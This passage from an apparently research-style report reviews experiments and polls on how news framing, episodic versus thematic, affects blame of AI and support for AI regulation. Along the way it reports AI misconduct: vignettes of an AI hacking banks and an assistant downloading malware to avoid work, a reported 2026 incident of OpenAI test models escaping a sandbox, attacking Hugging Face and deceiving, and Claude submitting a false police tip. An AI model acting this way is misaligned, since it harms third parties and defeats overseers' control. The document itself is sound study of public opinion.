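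The poll does not cleanly measure either kind. "Bears the most responsibility" could mean having caused the breach or having to pay for it, and a question about rules encourages people to choose some. The answers on responsibility add up to 99 percent, so the AI system itself was apparently not an answer option.

### Automated drivers and human drivers

The pedestrian crash experiment had a human driver. Other researchers have described the same crash to two groups, changing only whether a person or a machine was driving.

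*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. In one, 198 people each read six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash. In the other, 317 people each read five. The situations were simple, complex or, in the larger study, novel, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. The reported statistics imply a gap in blame of roughly 0.3 standard deviations in each study.

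The type of situation affected blame more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. On a scale up to 100, average blame in the larger study was about 73 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed machines more than humans in novel situations too, although such situations tend to confuse machines and might justify some leniency. They also thought the machine more likely than the human to make a mistake, which doesn't fit well with the common explanation that people judge machines' failures more harshly because they expect more of them.

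Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, found that people blamed an automated vehicle more than a human driver in five of six road scenarios, including one in which a child runs out between parked cars. The exception was a scenario in which passengers who have just got off a bus step into the road, where people blamed the human driver more. The study showed 206 people in Britain all six scenarios, each with three endings: a near miss, a crash without injuries and a crash with injuries. Half the participants read that the driver was an autonomous system with an impeccable safety record, and half read that it was an experienced human with the same record.

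The differences in blame were modest. Who was driving explained about 4 percent of the variation in blame in the five scenarios and 3 percent in the bus scenario. People blamed the automated vehicle more only when there was a crash, not when it narrowly missed someone.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a good human driver to anticipate bus passengers crossing the road, and expect a machine to react faster when there is no warning. They tested this on another 200 people by varying how much warning the pedestrian gave. In one version, for example, a pedestrian at the kerb faces the road before stepping out, and in another the pedestrian faces away and steps backward. People blamed the human driver more when the warning was clear and the machine more when there was little warning. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.032), so it is plausible but not established.

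Participants' attitudes to driverless cars before the experiment predicted how much they trusted the system afterwards (correlations of 0.50 to 0.62) but hardly predicted blame (0.13 at most). If this holds outside the laboratory, the details in an episodic story could affect blame for that one failure, while trust in the technology would depend more on readers' existing attitudes.

These experiments probably overstate blame for the machine itself. Franklin and colleagues asked only about the driver, and Zhang and colleagues asked about the driver and third parties at the scene. Someone who thought the manufacturer was at fault could express that only by blaming the car.

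### When a person and a machine share the task

The nurse and Sortwell acted together, so Westmere differs from a crash with one driver. In an earlier study that Zhang and colleagues describe, people blamed a human driver more than an automated system when the two shared control of a car and both made errors.

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving vehicle. *What Can We Learn from Fatal Automated Vehicle Crashes* (King, 2023) recounts that American prosecutors charged the person at the wheel with negligent homicide and did not hold Uber criminally responsible. Footage showed that the detection system had failed while Herzberg was clearly visible. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

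Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how far blame depends on who made the decision. Participants from Britain and the United States read about a human and an AI system whose joint actions led to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated the blame of each on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

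| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking banks; AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money; AI decides to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides for itself to seek money and to hack banks | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to make money by hacking banks; human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money; human decides to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

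People mostly blamed whoever chose the illegal method. But when the human or the AI gave the full instruction and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. Blame did not change when the AI also set its own goal, perhaps because choosing to rob banks already seemed bad enough.

In a further experiment with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI to the scenario. In one version the company released the system even though its own tests had shown that it could attack banks. In the other it skipped the tests. People judged the company highly responsible for causing the harm, about equally in both versions. Mentioning the company lowered the ratings for the human user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but left the ratings for the AI almost unchanged.

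This suggests that if a reporter added a sentence about how Sortwell's maker had tested the program, readers might blame the nurse less without blaming Sortwell any less. The comparison is loose, because the nurse was careless at worst and nobody at Westmere meant any harm.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for unintended harms by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, even though a court can't make an AI pay damages. Each juror judged two of four cases: a scam using a cloned voice, an AI weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a business's data.

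About 36 percent of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case, but three-quarters of the individual verdicts gave it none. Jurors gave it some fault in almost 40 percent of verdicts on the manuscript and data cases, where the company had also contributed to the harm, but in only 16 percent of those on the scam and 10 percent on the weight-loss plan. Jurors therefore often blamed the AI when there was also a case against the company, although they could also blame it instead of the company. One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for the lost data and placed no separate blame on the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion."

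Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with the same verdict on the manuscript: 10 percent for the author, 40 for the company, 35 for the editor who used the AI, and 15 for the AI. They reassigned the AI's 15 points in different ways:

- One gave all 15 to the company.
- Another raised everyone's share in proportion, to 12, 47 and 41 percent.
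- The remaining juror raised the author to 25 percent and the editor to 45, and cut the company to 30.

If the company should inherit all of the AI's fault, jurors moved some of it to the victim or the user in 73 percent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, the figure is 27 percent. The choice between these baselines is a legal and moral question, but even the lower figure means some victims would lose compensation because jurors had at first blamed a machine.

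When the jurors thought that one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent if the same shares had been randomly shuffled. A thematic story could plausibly affect this judgment by reporting what a company knew. For example, the thematic Westmere story reports 23 earlier cases, which makes the death look easier to foresee and prevent. But the experiment did not vary what jurors knew about earlier incidents.

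Headline wording may also affect whom readers blame. An invented example, "AI deletes firm's customer records", presents the AI as the culprit, though it can't apologise, pay compensation or be taken to court. Nguyen and colleagues did not test headlines, but their results give reporters a reason to name the company in the same sentence as the AI.

### From one system to the others

Viewers who blame a mugger don't usually conclude that people in general are muggers, but readers may be quicker to generalize from one AI system's failure to other AI systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants in total, on what people infer about another system or person after one fails.

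In one experiment, 205 people read a version of a real news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36). Longoni and colleagues use the term "algorithmic transference" for this greater tendency to generalize from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person.

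Two other experiments used different articles, one about a couple whom Michigan had wrongly accused of unemployment fraud and the other about a charity's report on errors in Universal Credit, a British welfare payment. The Universal Credit article named no victim. The Dobbs article is plainly episodic and the Universal Credit article is closer to thematic, but the effects were almost the same size (d = 0.34 for the couple and 0.35 for Universal Credit). Participants were not randomly assigned to the different articles, and the samples differed, so this is only weak evidence that the frame matters little to transference.

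Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as much more alike than they see humans. In a test with 403 people, the gap disappeared when participants read that different states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. In another test, with 304 people, it disappeared when a human made the final decision in the second state. When either fact is true, a reporter could add it to a story in one sentence.

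These comparisons show that people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. They don't show how much a failure lowers trust, because every participant read about one. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a group that did not. Some participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to get out of its tasks, and others read about one that followed normal procedure.

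In a study of 720 people, participants thought worse of an assistant that had misbehaved and of similar assistants, and the effect was about as strong for human assistants as for chatbots. In a follow-up with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal. Participants thought worse of AIs in general after the AI misbehaved, but a human's misconduct did not lower their opinion of humans in general. They judged the AI less harshly than a human who had done the same thing. A story about an AI's misconduct could therefore damage the reputation of AI more than that of the system involved.

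If transference works this way outside experiments, an episodic AI story has some of the same effect as a thematic one. Readers of Ellen Marsh's story may start to distrust the triage software at their own hospital, although the story mentions no other hospital. This distrust falls short of the blame for government that Iyengar expected from thematic news, because readers could conclude that such software is bad and just avoid it. In one of the benefits experiments, people who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for disability payments from a state that used an algorithm (d = 0.27).

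### Do the blamed parties respond?

Richards and colleagues studied the AI Incident Database and found that an identifiable responsible party did not bring more accountability. The database's editors had marked 48 of its 962 incidents as having a response.

| Who was behind the system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a response |
|---|---|---|
| One known organisation developed and deployed it | 45% | 33% |
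| Neither developer nor deployer known | 9% | 29% |

The percentages for incidents with a response are based on only a few cases. One known organisation was behind about 16 of them, compared with the 22 its share of all incidents would predict, and that gap could be chance. Incidents with no known developer or deployer account for about 14, compared with a predicted four or five. That gap is too large to be chance, but its explanation has little to do with companies' behaviour.

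The editors meant to record public statements by developers and deployers, but they also marked reactions from victims, parents, police and lawmakers. Only five of the 163 marked reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. When nobody knows who made or used a system, any response has to come from someone else. The figures are therefore better evidence of where the public and politicians reacted than of whether companies accept responsibility.

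About 80 percent of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). In one case, AI-generated nude pictures of girls reportedly circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. The police never recovered the images. Parents organised meetings, a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied in Washington, and state lawmakers promised legislation. With no culprit to punish, people seem to have quickly shifted their attention from who caused the harm to who could prevent it.

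Known companies could more easily shift the blame. When a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson replied that customers could adjust the model themselves. Sortwell's maker could say the same about Westmere. After its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, Microsoft published a blog post. When a different incident harmed an organisation, it opened a formal investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations can demand better answers than individual users, though they call the evidence tentative.

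Because the database relies on news, it is biased towards incidents that journalists found surprising or controversial. Someone must also have submitted the report, which is almost always in English. A few people have submitted hundreds of reports each. One of them told the researchers that they stopped working on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

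The same bias affects which responses are recorded. If a hospital quietly compensated Ellen Marsh's family, or an inspector made it change its software without telling the press, the database would show no response. Outrage over a deepfake makes news by itself, so the database probably exaggerates the difference between cases that provoke public anger and cases that companies settle in private.

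## Do news frames change support for regulating AI?

No published experiment seems to have shown some people episodic coverage of AI and others thematic coverage, then asked both groups about regulation. The closest is the mass-shooting study by Sukumar and colleagues, which kept the charts the same and varied the text. Episodic text provoked stronger emotions, which could shift attitudes indirectly even when the text did not persuade people directly. Participants also thought the same data leaned more towards advocacy when the text was episodic. Readers of Ellen Marsh's story might likewise pity her but suspect the reporter of campaigning.

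Researchers have compared other kinds of AI news, such as good news with bad news, and warnings of catastrophe with reports of everyday harm. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about episodic and thematic frames, but they give an idea of how much a single text can change support for regulation. The difference in effect between two stories about the same failure will probably be smaller than the difference between reading a story and reading none.

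### Good news and bad news

In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, some American adults read a mock news article about either the benefits of AI (426 words) or its risks (405 words). Both articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, one described lessons tailored to each student and the other described students who no longer learn to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI, which the other groups also read. The analysis covers 3,036 people surveyed in May 2024. The table shows differences from the control group on seven-point scales.

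| Outcome | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | -0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | -0.67 |
| The federal government should regulate AI's development | No significant change | +0.21 |

Based on the reported p-values, the 0.67 fall in people's judgment of AI is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and the 0.21 rise in support for regulation is roughly 0.12. The risks article therefore changed people's judgment of AI about three times as much as it changed their support for regulation. The estimate for judgment of AI is less certain because the paper reports the same pair of figures (0.24 and -0.67) for support for developing AI further, which may be a copying error.

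The comparison with the control group also has a flaw. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so no one in it was removed this way. The groups may therefore differ in patience as well as in what they read.

Shorter messages seem to have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used one-sentence frames and pictures in a national survey. Support for developing AI was 58 percent without a frame, 59 percent after a positive one and 55 percent after a negative one.

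*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found a similar gap between beliefs and policy. The study randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, that it uses a lot of energy, or nothing. Participants answered on scales from -100 to 100.

| Outcome | Control group's average | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
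|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | -29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | -4.2 | +5.4 |

If the groups were about equal in size, the 5.4-point rise is about 0.11 standard deviations, almost the same as in the mock-article experiment. It is significant on the one-sided test that Brodeur and colleagues planned (p = 0.027), but a two-sided test would give p = 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

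The positive text, which was about energy-efficient buildings, had a much larger effect on support for one other policy, subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems, which rose by 15.4 points. Perhaps a text most affects support for the policy it is about. If so, the Westmere stories should affect support for testing triage software more than support for regulating AI in general. But the same text also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, by 8 points, although chatbots have little to do with heating. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers group different technologies under the label "AI", much as Longoni and colleagues found for failures.

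Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made a significant difference to only one outcome, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment that tests news messages more directly. In a representative American survey, it varies both what a media message contains and who delivers it, on racial bias in automated decisions, jobs and the social effects of language models. The abstract gives no results.

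### Warnings of catastrophe

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two included only Americans (3,000 and 4,800 people), and the other included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

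Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with their opening lines, which were all about one of three topics (existential risks, immediate harms or benefits). Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are and how much they would matter.

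The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently change concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment they lowered the rated impact of these harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which was borderline significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but they had no significant effect in the third. People rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen.

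This is good evidence about risk judgments but little evidence about support for regulation. The second experiment included questions about support for AI governance and policies, and the first included a request to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the results section covers only the risk ratings. Hoes and Gilardi's data are public, so another researcher could check whether the headlines that raised fear of catastrophe also raised support for rules. That check still would not compare episodic and thematic coverage, since a headline on either kind of risk can report one event or a trend.

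In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a "Doomsday" group read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major societal harms. Ninety-seven Americans in this group passed a reading test and answered questions before and after reading. Afterward, they viewed AI's overall effect on society less positively. The data fit a change in this view about 147,000 times better than no change, a ratio called a Bayes factor. Participants also lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37).

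Participants hardly changed how they assigned blame when they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harms in short scenarios. The evidence favoured no change for the user (4.8 to 1) and for the developer or deployer (3.3 to 1), and it was inconclusive for the AI system. It was also inconclusive on whether participants became more worried about humans losing control of AI, which is surprising because they had read several pages about catastrophe.

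The Doomsday results compare the same people before and after reading, with no control group that read something else. Participants could probably guess how the researchers expected their answers to change. The two surveys also used different questions on blame, loss of control and safety testing, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so the drop in confidence in testing may partly reflect harder questions the second time. The result still matters because frightening coverage could weaken support for a remedy as well as strengthen it. Someone who concludes that tests can't catch dangerous behaviour may see little point in a law that requires tests, and may want a ban instead.

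The main part of the study tested wording by having another 718 people read passages about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plain terms. The human-like version, for example, described how models "think" and make decisions, while the plain version described "the mechanisms behind them". Across the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording for all outcomes but one, where it was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to the substance of a text than to its language. This fits the objection that readers of thematic stories change their views because they learn new facts.

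Grammar may matter more than vocabulary when readers judge a particular harm. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, found that making an AI the grammatical agent of a sentence affects how people divide responsibility between the AI and its makers. Hou and colleagues used general explainers, which give readers less reason to blame anyone than a headline such as "AI deletes firm's customer records" would.

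### Explaining the system behind the harm

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a guide for advocates that favours thematic explanation. It reports that Americans tend to blame harm from AI on the person using it and overlook the technology, the companies and the market. People who think this way look for ways to control "bad actors" and underestimate the need for regulation. This argument is close to Iyengar's.

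The FrameWorks finding is hard to reconcile with YouGov's finding that most Britons blamed the company for the 2026 testing incidents. The kind of harm may explain the difference. When a company tests its own system, there is no outside user for the public to blame, as there is with a scam or a deepfake. FrameWorks also did much of its research before those incidents, and in another country.

The guide recommends real-life examples that explain how a harm comes about, which amounts to a mixed story. One sample message describes police using software to decide where to send patrols. The software relies on past arrests, which are more common in Black neighbourhoods because police have patrolled them more heavily, so it sends more police to the same places. Like an episodic story, the message has a concrete setting, but it has no victim or date and focuses on how the harm comes about.

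According to the FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the survey experiments behind the guide ran from July 2022 to March 2023, mostly before the public had much experience of ChatGPT. Across three waves, 7,867 American adults read either one of 32 short messages or nothing. The messages included definitions of AI, metaphors, and a pair of statements, one saying that society has a responsibility to prevent harm and the other that the government does.

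Some messages improved understanding. Reading that AI echoes the biases of the powerful raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent compared with the control group. A version that mentioned bias but not power raised it by only 1.75 percent.

The surveys also asked about policies, such as a right to sue companies whose AI products cause harm, but the published charts show effects only on understanding. The messages may not have changed policy support, but the experiments were poorly suited to detecting a small effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 225 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations or more. That is more than twice the effect of a one-sided article on support for regulation in the experiments described above.

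### A real incident in place of executives' warnings

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warning people directly about extinction may not be the best way to mobilise them. It cites the Center for AI Safety's widely publicised 2023 statement on AI risk and finds little strong evidence that such warnings raised public interest in regulation. The article bases its argument on psychology and opinion research and does not test it.

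In the summer of 2026 the consultancy Engagious happened to run something like a test of this question. It used dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show how they react to a message as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, and considers conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women separately.

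The July script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before August, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Respondents now found catastrophic risk more plausible, and Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable".

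An episodic story thus seems to have done what the opinions of prominent people did not, but focus groups are weak evidence for this. Engagious did not randomly assign people to scripts, so the August participants may have differed from the July ones. The groups also met two to three weeks apart, with other AI news in between. The report doesn't give the number of participants or any scores that would show the size of the effect.

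Engagious also replaced the script's claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. It then added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator*. Either change could have made the later warnings easier to accept. Even a perfect experiment with these scripts would have compared an event with an appeal to authority, and neither script gave a thematic account of how often AI systems escape their test environments.

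FrameWorks found what looks like the opposite effect in its focus groups, where examples from health care, policing and child welfare moved the conversation away from AI as a threat to humanity and towards preventing harm. The two results are compatible if a concrete case makes people think about the kind of danger it illustrates, such as bias in a story about police patrols or escape in a story about a model that got out. Episodic framing may therefore have no consistent effect on how people judge AI risk in general.

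The July groups already supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The Hugging Face story therefore made a risk seem more plausible to people who mostly wanted the rules anyway.

### Risk, blame and policy support can move apart

A study that measures only one of these outcomes can't stand in for the others. The table sets out what each project found.

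| Project | Risk judgment | Blame | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock articles, 2025 | Large change in both directions | Not measured | Small rise after the risks article, no fall after the benefits article |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophe seemed more within AI's capability | Not measured | Measured, but not among the main results |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Large change in beliefs about the environment | Not measured | Small changes |
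| Hou and colleagues (Doomsday) | AI's effect on society seemed worse | Little or no change for users and developers | Not measured |
| FrameWorks Institute | Some messages made harm from bias clearer | Not measured in the surveys | Measured, but not among the charted results |
| Engagious | Catastrophe seemed more plausible | Not reported | Already present in July |

Risk judgments changed in every row of the table. Support for regulation changed much less in the two experiments that report both. Only one project measured blame, and it found no change in the blame assigned to the two human parties. In Iyengar's theory, news stories affect policy views by changing whom people blame, so the table has the least data on the step the theory depends on.

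People's judgments of risk can change without changing their support for regulation. A reader of the Westmere story could come to see triage software as far more dangerous but not change her mind about testing it, because she had assumed that someone already tested it or had already wanted tests. She might also conclude that the danger is real but doubt that the government could handle it. One liberal woman in the August groups asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

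### When most people already want rules

A news story can do little to raise support that is already high. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gives people arguments for and against a policy before asking their opinion. In its survey, 79 percent favoured requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use. A story could raise that figure by at most 21 points, which would require persuading everyone who was opposed or undecided.

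When most readers already strongly support a policy, a survey can miss differences between frames. Suppose a thematic story about Westmere gives readers a stronger reason to want testing than an episodic one does. If four in five readers in both groups already chose the top answer, the survey would show almost no gap. A gap is still possible when support starts high. In the pedestrian crash experiment, support for road changes rose from 85 to 93 percent after the thematic story.

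The ceiling can't fully explain the small effects, because it limits only increases in support. Support had plenty of room to fall, yet the article on AI's benefits did not reduce it, and Brodeur and colleagues' positive text reduced it by a statistically uncertain 4 points. Their control group averaged 41.7 out of a possible 100, so support also had room to rise. Support for regulating AI may be hard to shift with one text, perhaps because many people want rules for any powerful technology, whether they think it good or bad.

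If nearly everyone already supports regulating AI, harder survey questions would help show whether news stories change opinion. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, made people choose between options and presented most options with the strongest objection to them. Mandatory safety standards still won every time they were offered, so forced choices alone may not be enough. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals that differ in several features at once, such as whether the rules aim at safety or innovation and whether governments or technology firms set them. News stories might change which feature people care about most, even if overall support for regulation stays high.

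Support also depends on how the question is worded. Engagious found that conservatives accepted specific interventions more readily than "more regulation" in general. An experiment could ask about both, since support for regulation in general has more room to rise among conservatives, and specific interventions are closer to what a legislature would vote on.

### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would vary the frame and the statistics separately and hold every other fact constant. For the Westmere case, this would require four versions of the same story.

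| | Without statistics | With statistics |
|---|---|---|
| **Episodic** | The headline and opening are about Ellen Marsh. A later sentence explains that other hospitals use such software and that no regulator tests it. | The same, plus the forty hospitals, the doubling in two years and the 23 reported cases. |
| **Thematic** | The headline and opening are about hospitals adopting untested software. Marsh's death follows as an example. | The same, plus the same three figures. |

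All four versions would include the sentence about the missing regulator, which only the thematic story had before. They would also need to be the same length, name the same patient and include the same remark from her daughter. Otherwise the episodic version would differ in its exemplar as well as its frame, the confound that Shah and colleagues found in Iyengar's work. Thematic stories with a named patient are a little unusual, but newspapers do print them.

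Each explanation predicts a different pattern in support for testing:

- If thematic frames direct attention to institutions, as Iyengar argued, support should be higher after both thematic versions, with or without the figures.
- If single cases build demand for action, support should be higher after both episodic versions, at least a week later.
- If readers respond only to information, the figures should raise support equally in both frames, and the frame should make no difference.
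- If one story has little effect however a reporter tells it, all four groups should give much the same answers.

After reading, participants should estimate how many patients in a thousand such software misjudges and how serious a typical error is. They should then divide blame for Marsh's death among the patient, the nurse, the hospital, Sortwell's maker and the regulator, and say separately who ought to prevent the next such death. They should choose between policies last. Asking these questions separately would show whether a frame changes blame without changing policy support, or the reverse.

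The researchers should also check that readers noticed the frame. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), an experiment on factory robots that work alongside people, first confirmed that people rated positive and negative articles differently, then looked for effects on opinion. For Westmere, a question such as "Was this story mainly about one case or about a wider problem?" would be enough. A second question could ask whether the reporter seemed to be campaigning, given what Sukumar and colleagues found about episodic text.

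### How many people it would take

To compare two groups of equal size, researchers need about

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group, where d is the smallest effect they want to detect. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 from 80 percent power, which means that the experiment would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five.

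Researchers can compare the frames by pooling the two episodic versions and the two thematic ones, so each "group" in the formula is half of the whole sample. Comparing two particular versions takes a larger sample, with n people in each of the four. Testing whether the figures matter more in one frame than in the other takes four times as many people as comparing the frames, because it compares one difference with another.

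| Smallest effect (d) | People per group | Total to compare the two frames | Total to compare any two versions | Total to test whether the figures change the frame's effect by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 390 | About 780 | About 1,570 | About 3,140 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 6,280 | 12,560 |

The 0.1 row is the realistic one, because reading a whole article on AI's risks moved support for regulation by only about 0.12 standard deviations compared with reading no article, and the difference between two accounts of the same death is probably smaller. An experiment with 390 people per group could easily miss a difference that small, and its researchers might wrongly conclude that frames don't matter. Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments had 10,800 participants in total, so a study of the size in the 0.1 row is feasible.

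Researchers could use a smaller sample if they asked about regulation before people read anything. If answers before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer cuts the required sample by about half. However, people may guess the purpose of the study or stick to their first answer. Researchers would need to recruit more people if they asked again a week later, when the figures will have faded from memory. If a quarter of participants don't come back, comparing the frames would require recruiting about 4,200 people instead of 3,140.

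These sample sizes assume a single incident, and a result about triage software might not hold for a wrongful arrest or a leaked customer database. The researchers could write four versions of the story for each of several incidents and assign each participant one story at random. The total need not grow much if the frame has a similar effect across incidents, but they would need the full sample for each incident if the frame has an effect for hospital software and none for police software.

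## Did coverage of the 2026 AI incidents change public opinion?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face. The few polls that asked the same question before and after the attack show little change in public opinion. The survey best suited to detecting a change ended two days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

### From a cyberattack to a "warning shot"

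On July 16, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but did not know whose they were. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the models were its own. Three days later, reporters were already writing about what should be done.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model and What Needs to Change* (Booth, 2026), published in Time, briefly describes the event and then mostly discusses remedies: requiring companies to disclose incidents, containing models better and monitoring them as they work. Booth reports that many people called the attack a "warning shot". California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal this one. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company,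 and Booth adds that Anthropic disclosed one of its own in April.

This story is mixed under Chuan and colleagues' coding rule. It opens with one event, places it among others and makes companies and lawmakers responsible for prevention. Iyengar would expect such a story to raise support for regulation more than a plain report of the attack would.

On the same day, Forlini (2026) wrote a more episodic story for Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. It is mostly about what OpenAI had not yet explained, such as how the models worked together. But in it, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asks for more openness across the industry about how companies use their own AI internally, and an executive at the software company Replit warns that what looks like an "outlier event" may become much more common.

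The coverage may have been thematic partly because journalists had few details to report. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told them the company was still investigating, so they turned to experts, who tend to talk about rules and systems. This explanation is a guess based on two articles, both from magazines with well-informed readers. Most participants in Engagious's August dial tests had not heard of the incident.

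### One false tip in Philadelphia

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. The company described a pattern across many cases, but some outlets built their stories around one, in which a Claude model submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

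Fortune's headline began "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip", while the Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, led with "Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites". Fortune's version has a specific place, Philadelphia, an injured party and a quotable complaint, since the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". But the police had marked the tip as spam, so a reader of that version might reasonably conclude that little had happened. The Business Times version tells readers that the tip was one of several incidents.

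The polls below can't show which of the two headlines had more effect, because all of them came before Anthropic's report. The last, from the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, appeared on October 8. Comparing the headlines would make a good experiment.

### The same question before and after July

Polls can show a change in opinion only if pollsters ask a question in the same words before and after the news. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) share a question on whether AI does more harm than good. YouGov (2026) asked Americans about the pace of AI in a poll for The Economist at the end of May, and polled on it again four days after OpenAI's disclosure.

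*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, has the best design. The centre interviewed about 1,300 adults in each of two waves, and 1,241 people took part in both. This makes it easier to separate changes of mind from differences between samples.

| Question | Answer counted | Before July 21 | After July 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: in "your day-to-day life", will AI "do more good than harm or do more harm than good"? | More harm | 44% (published April 2025); 55% (March 19–23, 2026) | 53% (published September 30) |
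| YouGov: is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? (paraphrased) | About the right pace | 22% (May 29–June 1) | 24% (July 25–27) |
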